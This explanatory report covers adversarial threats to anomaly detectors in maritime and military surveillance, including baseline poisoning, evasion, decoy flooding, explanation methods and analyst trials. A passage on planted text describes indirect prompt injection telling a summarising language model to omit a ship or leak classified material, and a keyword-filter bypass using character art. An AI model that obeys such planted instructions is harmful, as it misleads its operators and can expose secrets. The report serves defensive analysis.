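An adversary with 5% of the data achieves little. With half of it, the adversary can move the centre by a full radius, so that a crossing nearly 20 miles from the original centre raises no alert. This is a strong reason to limit how much any one source, owner or group of ships contributes to the baseline. The adversary's share of the local data also matters. Five survey ships are a tiny part of Baltic traffic, but if only ten ships a month pass a quiet stretch of cable and that stretch has its own baseline, those five supply half the data. Separate baselines for different areas or ship types can make alerts more relevant, but they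 also make poisoning easier.

The formula assumes that harmless traffic keeps the same average and that the detector keeps accepting all of it. In practice, as the centre moves, some harmless records on the far side fall outside the radius. If the detector then stops learning from them, the adversary's share of the remaining data grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard in which operators stop the learning and restore a safe version if the false-alarm rate exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.5% and an adversary who supplies 5% of the data, the largest average shift rises only from 0.53 to 0.58 miles.

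There is no such limit on how far the detector can shift if the adversary supplies all the new data. A detector that learns only from its latest 1,000 records would shift by three radii after 3,000 hostile records. One that keeps every record would shift that far after about 19,000, but it would also adapt very slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of computer attack. They calculated that an adversary would have to supply about 5% to 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack, the predicted minimum was 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. This is close agreement, but for only one attack. All 20 attacks lay less than a fifth of a radius outside the limit, so a small shift was enough. In the cable example, these would be crossings less than two miles outside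 the limit.

The bound covers only this type of detector. Isolation forests and autoencoders have no single centre, so operators cannot use the formula to decide that 5% is safe for them. Kloft and Laskov's practical advice probably still applies, because it does not depend on the formula. They suggest collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it. Operators can use the delay to test the updated detector on harmless records kept out of training. If false alarms on these records jump, the baseline may have moved in the wrong direction.

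Held-back data must come from a time and from sources that the adversary did not influence, and it gradually goes out of date. False alarms may then rise because, for example, a ferry company has changed its timetable, and only a person who knows about the change can explain the rise. A reviewer should therefore see which ships caused a change in the baseline. If 40 operators have moved north, there is probably a new shipping lane, but if one company's five ships account for most of the change, someone should find out why they are there.

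Anomaly detectors that monitor industrial plants have the same weakness. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which an attacker imitates the signals of faulty sensors while the detector retrains on operating data. The detector learns to treat those signals as normal and later misses a real attack that produces them.

### Hostile activity that scores as normal

An adversary who cannot influence the training can still adapt to the trained detector. Public AIS archives show what ordinary traffic looks like, so a hostile navy can estimate the baseline of another navy's detector without seeing the model. Kloft and Laskov make a similar assumption about computer networks, where an intruder can often watch the traffic that the detector learns from.

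Much of the research on evasion concerns images, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a model misidentify an object. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods work without knowledge of the model's design and typically need fewer than 1,000 trial inputs, as long as the attacker sees the model's answer to each one. A captain at sea doesn't see the anomaly score and can observe, at most, whether a patrol aircraft arrives, which may happen for other reasons.

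Many laboratory attacks also change numbers in a file rather than anything in the world. A program might lower a track's anomaly score by altering the speed at one point, but a real ship that changes speed also changes all its later positions. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security detectors in which methods borrowed from image research produced examples that could not exist as real data. Other researchers have disguised Android malware so that it still works, which shows that evasion while meeting real-world constraints is possible, but harder. A published fall in detection from, say, 95% to 20% means little for a watch centre unless the testers confirmed that a real ship or network user could have produced the altered records.

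The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns phishing, in which fake web pages trick people into giving away passwords. A commercial detector sent pages it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive the detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than advanced mathematics. This 2% does not measure how often such tricks succeed, because the sample excluded pages that the detector classified confidently. The most successful disguises would have passed without reaching an analyst.

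Evasion at sea is likely to be just as simple. A survey ship, for example, can keep to the shipping lane. But the hostile task limits how normal a ship can appear. A ship that intends to damage a cable has to cross it, and one that drags an anchor will struggle to maintain its normal speed. Detectors that look for what an attacker cannot avoid doing are therefore harder to evade than those that flag anything unusual.

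The best-known technical defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers generate deceptive examples and add them to the training data with the correct labels. It makes models more resistant, but it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary data. It is also poorly suited to unsupervised detectors, because there are few known threats to vary. Other methods can guarantee that a model's output stays the same if the input changes by less than a set amount. That would help if a ship slightly altered its speed, but not if it took a different, ordinary route, because the change to the input would be too large. Developers' own tests also deserve some suspicion. Vassilev and colleagues mention a study in which researchers broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

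### Planted text

Text is easier to falsify than a ship's voyage. An adversary with enough accounts can post the same false claim many times in different words, which triggers a burst alert and makes the claim appear to come from several independent sources.

Steady flooding can also hide a real burst. In the earlier example, the monitor's baseline was 20 posts a day about warships in a port, and its alert threshold was 34. If an adversary adds 60 posts a day for several months, the baseline rises to 80 and, under the same Poisson assumption, the threshold rises to 107. If the adversary then stops and residents write 100 posts in a day about a newly arrived warship, five times their usual number, the monitor raises no alert. This is poisoning, and similar defences apply. Operators can keep an older baseline for comparison, limit how much each account or group of accounts contributes, and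 investigate any long, unexplained rise.

Vassilev and colleagues describe an early example of data poisoning, a 2008 attack on an email filter. The attackers, researchers who knew how the filter worked, used spam messages containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. After learning from these messages, the filter began to treat legitimate email as spam. Language models can also be poisoned, since an adversary with little money could control part of the public data that developers use for training.

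*Prompt injection* needs only one document. The adversary includes an instruction for the language model, for example to leave a certain ship out of its summary, and waits for a monitor to collect the document. This can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the document as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish them. The adversary needs no access to the monitor and may not know which monitor will collect the document.

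The 2025 NIST taxonomy calls this *indirect* prompt injection, because the instruction arrives through a document rather than from the person using the model. Vassilev and colleagues list it under attacks on integrity, availability and privacy. In a text monitor, an integrity attack could add a false claim to a summary or remove a true one. An availability attack could make the model produce nothing useful. A privacy attack could make it reveal other material it can access, which is a particular concern for tools that combine open sources with classified intelligence, like the one in the Chinese ship case. If the model can also open web links or send messages, a hostile page might make it pass on secrets.

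Filters that search for suspicious phrases offer only partial protection. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the word appeared as a picture made of keyboard characters. It is safer to assume that some malicious instructions will get through and to limit what the model can do if it follows them. A model that reads public web pages should not be able to open classified files or send anything. The analyst should also be able to run a word search over the collected originals. If the ship's name appears in 12 documents but not in the summary, the summary is faulty, whether by accident or through manipulation.

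### Using up the analysts' time

An adversary can also feed junk data to a detector that is working as intended, causing so many false alarms that the operators may switch the system off. Kloft and Laskov call this a "red herring" attack.

An adversary can do harm with far fewer decoys than that. With 100 random checks a day, the watch centre in the earlier example finds about four of the nine real alerts among its 209. If an adversary adds 400 false alerts, the centre finds one or two. A fixed limit on alerts can be even worse. If the system passes on only the 40 highest-scoring tracks, 40 decoys that score higher than the real alerts push every real alert off the list.

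Faking ships' positions costs much less than sending real decoy ships. On 10 March 2026 JMIC reported more than 600 satellite-navigation disruptions in its area within 24 hours. A detector that treated each as a separate anomaly would have flooded its analysts with alerts, even if the interference was not meant to do that. Software can group the disruptions into one alert, "positions off the Emirates are unreliable", which an analyst can deal with in minutes. But the group may include a ship that really is heading for a cable, and an analyst who closed the group would dismiss that alert too. It would be better to stop relying on AIS in that area and use radar to check which ships are near the cable.

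Unlike poisoning or evasion, flooding is hard to hide, because analysts notice when their queue of alerts triples. They may not be able to clear the queue, but they can warn commanders that a report of no threats from that day is unreliable.

### Which deceptions reach the analyst too

A human check works best against a false alarm when the analyst can compare it with evidence the adversary doesn't control. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* leaving Odessa for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but witnesses and a live webcam confirmed that both ships were still docked there in Odessa. An analyst who had instead checked a second ship-tracking website might well have found the same false track, and could have taken it for confirmation.

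Prompt injections that remove a claim, most evasion attacks and many poisoning attacks are meant to prevent an alert, which leaves the analyst with nothing to check. Randomly checking unflagged tracks helps little. Suppose one disguised ship passes every day among nearly 20,000 unflagged tracks, and the team checks 20 of these at random. The team has about a one in 1,000 chance of picking the ship on any day, and only about a 31% chance of picking one at least once in a year. It would do better to check 20 ships near cables and bases instead, whatever their scores.

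An exposed forgery can also make analysts distrust true data. On 23 June, four days after the false voyage to Sevastopol, HMS *Defender* sailed past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside waters that Russia claims. Russia claimed that its forces fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. The destroyer was broadcasting AIS, but an analyst who had just learned to disregard *Defender*'s tracks near Crimea could easily have dismissed this one. Only the false messages contained the pattern found in the Swedish case, so it would have been safer to reject messages with that pattern than to distrust all of the ship's tracks.

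## What an analyst can learn from an opaque score

Analysts need some idea of what to look for when they compare an alert with outside evidence. Suppose a tanker slows from 12 knots to 2 over an undersea cable and turns by 36 degrees. An autoencoder trained on passing tankers gives it a score of 80 out of 100. The alert threshold is 60, so the analyst receives an alert showing only the ship's name and the score.

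The analyst will want to know why the model gave this score, what happened at sea and whether it was hostile. The model gave the score because tankers in its training data seldom moved like this. The wind may have turned the ship after its engine failed, or the crew may have dropped an anchor. Whether dropping an anchor was hostile depends on the crew's intentions, since crews also do this in emergencies.

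Software that explains a model shows only why the model produced a score. Even a perfect explanation, "low speed and a large turn", fits an engine failure as well as sabotage. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) starts from this gap between unusual and hostile activity, which Sommer and Paxson had also described. An explanation can still save time by showing the analyst where to start. If speed and course produced the score, a repair report may resolve the alert. If a long gap between messages produced it, the analyst should check the receiver first.

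### Error per feature

Most explanations are *feature attributions*, which divide a score among the input features that contributed to it. An autoencoder provides a simple one because it already measures the error for each feature. If this tanker has the same errors as the slowing tanker in the earlier example, speed accounts for 64% of the total error, the turn for 36% and the other two features for less than 1%.

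The error can also spread to correct features, because an autoencoder compresses all the features together. In the earlier example of a ship that reports 12 knots but moves at 2, the autoencoder rebuilds both speeds as 7. The attribution would therefore give both speeds the same score, although only the reported speed is false.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the rise in the anomaly score. The value for feature i is

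φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. There are n features in total, and |S| of them are in S. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in S keep the tanker's values and the software fills in the rest from a group of reference ships. The formula thus averages how much the score rises when feature i is added, across every possible order of adding the features.

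To keep the calculation short, suppose only speed and course matter, and the reference ships all do 12 knots on a steady course.

| Speed | Course | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 knots | Steady | 10 |
| 2 knots | Steady | 30 |
| 12 knots | 36-degree turn | 40 |
| 2 knots | 36-degree turn | 80 |

Speed: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 40) = 30

Turn: ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 30) = 40

The two Shapley values add up to 70, the difference between the tanker's score and that of the reference ships. The turn has the higher Shapley value, but the speed has the larger error. Both calculations are correct. The error measures how badly the model rebuilt a feature, and the Shapley value measures how much the score depends on it. An analyst who sees only one of them will not know that the other reverses the order.

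The Shapley values also do not show that only the combination raised an alert. "Speed 30, turn 40" looks like two separate reasons for suspicion, but a slow tanker on a steady course would have scored 30 and a fast one that turned would have scored 40, both well below the threshold.

The result also depends on the reference ships. The next table keeps the model, the tanker and the score of 80 the same.

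| Reference ships | Their score | Value for speed | Value for turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 knots, steady course | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 knots, steady course | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| 12 knots, 36-degree turn | 40 | 40 | 0 |

An analyst needs to know which ships the software compared the tanker with. If those ships are slow because they are waiting for a berth, low speed cannot explain why the tanker scores higher. *A user-centric approach to explainable AI in a security operation center environment* (Eriksson, 2022) used 1,000 randomly chosen records of network traffic for comparison. A random sample of shipping data would consist mainly of the most common kinds of ship.

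Four features can form 16 possible sets, but 20 can form more than a million, so programs such as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) usually approximate the values. LIME, another common program, creates artificial records similar to the one in the alert and fits a simple linear model to their scores. Both can create records that could not exist, such as one in which a ship reports 2 knots while its positions imply 12. The explanation depends on the detector's scores for such records, and those scores may mean little.

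A simpler method is to read the explanation directly from the detector, but this can be close to useless. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) tested a built-in explanation for the isolation forest that counts the forest's cuts on each feature and gives more weight to early ones. On artificial data, where the responsible features were known, it ranked a responsible feature above an irrelevant one only about half the time, no better than chance. One likely reason is that the forest chooses features at random, so an irrelevant feature gets credit whenever it comes early. A built-in explanation for another detector, ECOD, did far better, so the quality of one detector's explanations is a poor guide to the quality of another's.

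### The nearest normal case

A *contrastive* explanation compares the alert with a similar case that would not have raised one. The software may find a real case in the archive or construct one by calculating the smallest change that would bring the score below the threshold. For our tanker, it could show "no alert if the ship had kept its speed" (a score of 40) or "no alert if it had kept its course" (a score of 30). Both are true, and which change counts as smaller depends on how the developer weighs 10 knots against 36 degrees.

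A counterfactual explanation can avoid the spread of errors. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives an example from a machine with an unbalanced rotor. Other methods explained the anomaly by changing every sensor signal, while the study's own method first selected the relevant features and changed only two signals. That leaves an engineer less to check, but the shorter explanation may still be wrong.

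The closest maritime evidence concerns collision avoidance on civilian ships. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising an automated system generally liked explanations that compared its proposed manoeuvre with alternatives, but their answers also indicated a higher workload. According to the study, some of the approval may fade as the novelty wears off.

### One feature at a time

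Siddiqui and colleagues propose showing the analyst one feature at a time, the most important first, until the analyst can decide. They call this ordered list a *sequential feature explanation* and judge it by how many features an analyst has to see before recognising a true anomaly. Fewer is better because analysts with hundreds of values to read may overlook the one that indicates a threat. If a detector flags 90% of threats and analysts recognise 80% of those, together they find only 72% of threats.

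Their method works with detectors that estimate how common each combination of values is. It starts with the rarest single value, then adds whichever feature makes the combination rarest. Suppose the tanker's change of course comes first. Its change in compass heading is almost as rare, but nearly every ship that changes course also changes heading, so adding heading makes the combination only slightly rarer. A change of course at 2 knots is much rarer, so speed comes second. A simpler method that ranks every feature separately might show course and heading first, giving the analyst nearly the same information twice.

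Siddiqui and colleagues tested the lists with simulated analysts, statistical models trained on labelled data, so the results do not show how people would use the lists. They also acknowledge that a list may not help an analyst clear a harmless record faster. This is a serious limitation for a watch centre where 200 of 209 alerts are false. The order may even make the tanker harder to clear. If a strong wind turned the ship in a month when strong winds are common, the wind speed will be near the end of the list, and the analyst may decide before reaching it.

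### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn the alert into a sentence such as "The tanker slowed and turned over the cable, consistent with a dragging anchor." This is easier to read than a row of Shapley values, but it mixes a description of the track with a guess about what happened. If the language model received only the track and the score, it produced a plausible reason without access to the autoencoder's calculation. If it also received the Shapley values, it may still have added the anchor explanation.

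Analysts can test part of such an explanation by changing the feature it mentions and scoring the record again. Replacing the tanker's turn with a steady course lowers its score from 80 to 30, so the turn did affect the score. An explanation that attributes the score to the ship's flag must be wrong, because the autoencoder never received the flag. Analysts can't test the claim about the anchor this way, because it concerns what happened at sea rather than how the model produced the score.

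*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports 582 responses from people who judged product images with the help of an explanation. In its own system, which calculates the verdict from the same named concepts it displays, 3.1% of explanations were misleading, compared with 11.7% and 18.4% in two systems that use a language model to put the verdict into words. The researchers were testing their own design, and factory defects are simpler than ship movements, but the difference is large. People also tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic, according to earlier research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

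### Trials with analysts

Developers often assume that explanations help people. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes how researchers at the University of Bristol added SHAP, LIME and two other explanation methods to detectors for a water-treatment test plant. Together, the detectors caught 40 of 41 attacks. According to the article, the explanations should increase operators' trust, but it describes no test with operators.

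*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that tests of explanations on people have had mixed results, and few studies have examined whether a more accurate explanation leads to better understanding. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that image attributions were about as accurate and simple in tasks where they did not help people as in tasks where they did. It suggests that attributions show people where to look in an image but not what to look for. Similarly, an analyst may learn that the tanker's speed mattered without learning what a speed of 2 knots means.

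Eriksson's study at the University of Oslo asked analysts what they thought of SHAP and LIME. He trained a neural network on labelled network traffic to detect reconnaissance, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses. He then interviewed ten people connected with one Norwegian security operations centre. Each saw one alarm from a written rule and one from the neural network. The neural network's alarm came with the three most important features according to SHAP and LIME, a table showing how common their values were in normal and hostile traffic, and a short text.

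Most interviewees found the explanations useful, and all liked the text. Some said that SHAP and LIME pointed them to features they would not have thought of checking. But they had difficulty with the numbers, because an analyst cannot easily tell whether a score of 0.18 is high or low. They found the two alarms about equally easy to interpret and about equally helpful in shortening the analysis, but thought the neural network required somewhat more knowledge.

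The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and an example in the thesis shows why approval is not enough. SHAP gave its highest score, 0.19, to a feature recording whether the traffic used a rare protocol. The traffic in the alarm did not use it, and neither did 93,000 of 93,007 normal records or any of the attacks. A feature with the same value in the alarm and in nearly all the reference records should get a Shapley score close to zero, because replacing the value changes nothing. The 0.19 therefore suggests an error in the processing. The explanation the interviewees saw ranked the same feature first.

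Three trials from 2025 and 2026 measured whether participants made correct decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Trust (0–100) | Workload (0–100) |
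|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 54.2 | 37.5 |
| Short text | 71% | 62.7 | 42.1 |
| "What would change if" | 78% | 71.4 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional text | 82% | 77.9 | 49.6 |

The contrastive explanation in the third row improved accuracy over the confidence bar and the short text, but it was the most tiring. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. Nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the trial cannot show whether any of the four is better than none. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the trust column "trust calibration", but the scores come from a questionnaire, and a high score does not show that people trusted the right recommendations. Novices sometimes accepted the short text uncritically.

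*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested software that selects the most relevant information for each alert. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used intrusion detection systems before, classified 65.4% of alerts correctly with all the features and 86.5% with the selection, a difference of 11 correct answers out of 52. The improvement came from choosing what to show. With the selection, participants also took less time per alert (142 seconds instead of 187), but their average trust was slightly lower (4.95 compared with 5.23). When they could switch between the selection and the full set, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

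The largest trial shows how a convincing explanation can do harm. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product on 167 security analysts, who each judged 25 emails. One group saw the AI's verdict and could open a file with its reasons, while a control group worked without AI. In each set of emails, the researchers had changed the AI's verdict on one malicious email to "not malicious" and substituted a plausible reason. The group with AI missed this email 46% of the time, and the control group missed it 17% of the time. When the AI wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes.

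Bono gave the same group both the verdict and the reasons, so we can't separate their effects. Another group that saw only the verdict would have helped. But the trial does show that a false reason doesn't reliably alert people to a false verdict. An analyst who read "waiting for a berth, like the previous tanker" might similarly close the alert about our tanker.

An analyst can also reach a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six cases based on alarms from their own systems. The analysts judged 83% correctly, but only 39% of their explanations identified the real cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the alarms well. In the tanker case, an analyst might correctly decide that the ship is harmless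 but think it is waiting for a berth, when its engine has failed and it needs help.

No published trial seems to have tested whether these explanations help military analysts judge alerts about ships. Moosmann and colleagues mention a simulation in which 30 analysts from the US Army Research Laboratory sorted network alarms, but it did not assess their explanations. The Oslo work is connected to defence through Grov, who wrote the published version, *Towards XAI in the SOC*, with Eriksson and is affiliated with the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. But Eriksson's thesis leaves military users to future research.

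### Models built from readable features

Developers can also build a detector from features that an analyst already understands. In *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (July 2026), Oliva, Tomei and Setola did this for cargo ships in the Baltic. They made a map of possible routes by placing 2,284 points in navigable water and joining nearby points wherever the straight line between them did not cross land. They used this map and a map of undersea cables to calculate features such as a voyage's deviation from the routes, its changes of speed, the time it spent within a set distance of a cable and its average speed there.

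"Forty minutes within 500 metres of a cable at 2 knots" is much more useful to an analyst than one of 256 numbers from a neural network. But a feature with a readable name may not measure what the name suggests. Oliva and colleagues divide the length of a ship's track by a length on a route network, and describe a high ratio as a sign of a detour. They calculate the network length by adding up the shortest paths between successive points on the ship's own track, so a wide detour lengthens both numbers and may leave the ratio close to one.

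The classifier is a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on whether a voyage is anomalous. Each tree applies a series of tests to the voyage's features. An analyst can see which features matter most overall, but would still need something like Shapley values to explain the result for one ship.

On test data, the model reached a ROC AUC of 0.837, which means a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal voyage about 84% of the time. This measure, called AUC in the telecoms study, is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of anomalies detected against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. At the threshold used in the study, the model detected 122 of 171 anomalies and wrongly flagged 38 of 172 normal voyages, a false-alarm rate of 22%. In the watch centre with 20,000 tracks and 10 threats a day, these rates would produce about 4,400 false alarms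 and seven real alerts.

The anomalies in the test were artificial. A random forest is a supervised model, so it learns from examples labelled normal or anomalous, which unsupervised detection is meant not to need. Oliva and colleagues had 858 real voyages, which they treated as normal, and hardly any known anomalies, so they generated another 858 tracks by adding wave-like deviations, random movements and other distortions. To imitate suspicious behaviour near cables, they roughly doubled the ships' speed there. But a ship that drags an anchor slows down, as our tanker did, so the model may have learned to look for the wrong change. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to test the model on independent, real anomalies.

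Operators who lack labels could give the same features to an isolation forest instead. Analysts would still see familiar quantities, and there would be no need to invent examples of sabotage. However, someone would have to choose the features in advance, and the detector would miss any hostile act that leaves them all normal.

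## How an analyst checks an alert and how the verdict changes the detector

An explanation of the score gives an analyst a starting point, but someone still has to find out what the tanker was doing when it slowed from 12 knots to 2 over a cable and turned by 36 degrees. Armed forces publish little about how their watch centres check such alerts, but it makes sense to start with any check whose result could make the others pointless.

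### From alert to verdict

The analyst should therefore first confirm that the data are real and current. To do this, the analyst opens the original AIS messages rather than the cleaned track and checks which receiver picked them up, when, and whether the positions fit the reported speeds. The analyst also checks how old the cable chart, the ship register and the baseline are.

Data processing alone can create an anomaly. For *Decoding Anomalies! Unraveling Operational Challenges in Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Validation*, Kim, Locke and colleagues worked for a year with a company whose software records manufacturers' use of chemicals. In their example, readings of 1.5 arrive daily at first and weekly later. If the software spreads the weekly readings over single days, they shrink to 0.3 and look too low. If it adds up the daily readings by week, they become 4.5 and look too high. An expert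 who saw the original readings could object that every one was 1.5. AIS has the same weakness, because a ship that leaves the range of coastal receivers may suddenly yield far fewer messages.

Next, the analyst needs a source that does not share the detector's input. For the tanker, this could be coastal radar or a patrol aircraft, but not a second website showing the same AIS messages. If radar shows nothing, the analyst also has to know whether it covers that spot.

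If the tanker really is over the cable, the analyst tests harmless explanations by working out what they should see if each were true. A ship with a failed engine drifts with the wind and the current. A ship waiting for a berth has a booking at a port, and usually other ships are waiting nearby. The analyst's own side may also be responsible, as it was when the *William Butler Yeats* zigzagged over a cable for a trial.

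The following invented figures show how these checks might reduce the 209 daily alerts in the 20,000-track example.

| Alerts left after | False alarms | Real threats | Chance that a remaining alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 200 | 9 | 4% |
| Checking the data | 170 | 9 | 5% |
| Comparing an independent source | 140 | 9 | 6% |
| Testing harmless explanations | 20 | 8 | 29% |

The first two checks barely raise the probability, because most of these false alarms come from real ships that behave unusually for innocent reasons. Testing harmless explanations raises it the most, but this is also the step where the centre can miss a threat, for example if a saboteur has reported an engine failure by radio. An explanation is therefore stronger evidence if someone other than the crew can confirm it, such as a port office or a tug company.

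The analyst then has to state how confident they are in the verdict and what it is based on. A commander can weigh a verdict such as "About 30% likely to be sabotage, position confirmed by radar, owner not yet reached." In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, says that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty about where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

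Finally, the analyst dismisses the alert, keeps watching the ship or escalates. How probable a threat must be to justify escalation depends on the action that would follow. Suppose a surveillance flight costs £20,000 and prevents £1 million of damage if the threat is real. The flight is worthwhile if the chance of a threat exceeds 2%. Nearly every alert passes that test before anyone checks it, so the real limit is the number of aircraft. Boarding a foreign ship requires much stronger evidence because a mistake can do far more harm than a wasted flight, as the near miss with the Chinese ship shows.

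Some alerts can be settled only by watching what happens next. Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*, describe two alerts from one attack in a DARPA dataset. The first showed only a short-lived program and a failed connection, which could have been innocent, and it became clear only from later events. When the second came, malicious software was already running and had contacted the attacker, so earlier events were enough to identify it as part of an attack. In a second dataset, adding data from the 40 minutes after an alert moved the genuine attack evidence from an average of 22nd place in the software's ranking to between 8th and 9th. The benefit varied with the length of the period, and the test involved no analysts.

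A watch centre also has to consider what a ship can do while an analyst watches it. Finland suspected the *Eagle S* of dragging its anchor for nearly 100 kilometres, which takes more than five hours even at 10 knots, so 40 minutes of watching would have left most of that time to act. However, a tanker already over a cable might damage it before the 40 minutes are up.

### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

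Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty in September 1983 when a computerised early warning system detected what looked like an American missile launch. With only minutes to decide, he correctly believed that the warning was false and, as Keating recounts, took the risk of not alerting his superiors to an attack. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

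In interviews years later, Petrov said that he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, but the system had reported only five. To put this argument from plausibility in numbers, suppose that one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, but that half of all system faults would produce a report of so few. A report of five missiles then divides the odds of a real attack by 50.

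Ground radar, which had detected no missiles, provided the independent evidence. Radar does not depend on the light that caused the satellite alert, so the same reflection could not have produced errors in both systems. But radar cannot detect missiles that are still below the horizon, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first and became stronger with each minute. Petrov was never certain that the alert was false, and he later put the odds at about even.

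Petrov's correct judgement, which people often cite to show why a human should make the final decision, does not show how many other officers would have reported an attack on the same evidence. Plausibility can also mislead analysts, because an adversary may know what they consider implausible. For example, if analysts assume that no saboteur would leave AIS switched on, saboteurs have a good reason to leave it on.

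### The out-of-date record in Minab

In 2026 the US military had evidence that could have corrected a targeting error, but it did not reach the people who approved the target. On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound, and US records still listed the site as military. The error was in a target-list record rather than an anomaly detector's alert, but the check that would have caught it is the same for both.

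Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the school and the base shared a compound in 2013, but that by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate school entrance. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. One US analyst noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites reporting that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image unless the staff had older pictures or did not recognise what they saw.

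*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting platform flagged old records that needed re-verification, and that commanders in a hurry set these warnings aside. Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous sites first. That order makes sense if the main worry is that a missile launcher has moved, but the record of a fixed site can also go out of date when a building's use changes.

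It is not established that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-supported targeting and command system, nominated the school. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites a former senior defence official who cautioned against assuming so, because the site had probably been on US target lists for years. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and that it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. If both accounts are right, the software helped to prioritise a target that people had supplied.

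Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to The Free Press Journal. So each side could assume the other was checking the age of the record. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

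American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking a recent image of each of 1,000 sites for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts, which is a heavy but possible load in the last days before a war. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials who described the inquiry could not say whether a review would have raised doubts. Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that defence officials intended to withhold the full findings until after the elections.

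A second source would have helped at Minab only if it was recent. Two databases that copied the same 2013 entry would both have listed the school as a military site.

### What the check does to the numbers

Each day, the watch centre's detector flags 9 of 10 threats and 200 harmless tracks, so 4% of its alerts are real. If analysts confirm 90% of the real alerts and wrongly accept 10% of the false ones, about 8 threats and 20 false alarms remain, so 29% of the accepted alerts are real. The detector and analysts together then miss about two threats a day, one that the detector didn't flag and one that an analyst dismissed.

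At ten minutes per alert, the 209 checks take about 35 hours a day, which is more than four analysts can do even if they work eight-hour shifts without a break. About 33 of those hours are spent on false alarms. The next table covers the same four analysts at each of the four thresholds from the earlier example.

| Threats flagged | False alarms | Hours of checking | Threats confirmed | False alarms accepted | Precision after the check |
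|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 600 | 102 | 8.6 | 60 | 12% |
| 9 | 200 | 35 | 8.1 | 20 | 29% |
| 6 | 20 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 93% |

Moving from the third row to the second takes about 30 more hours a day and finds nearly three more threats, which may well be worth it. Moving from the second row to the first takes another 67 hours a day and finds half a threat more.

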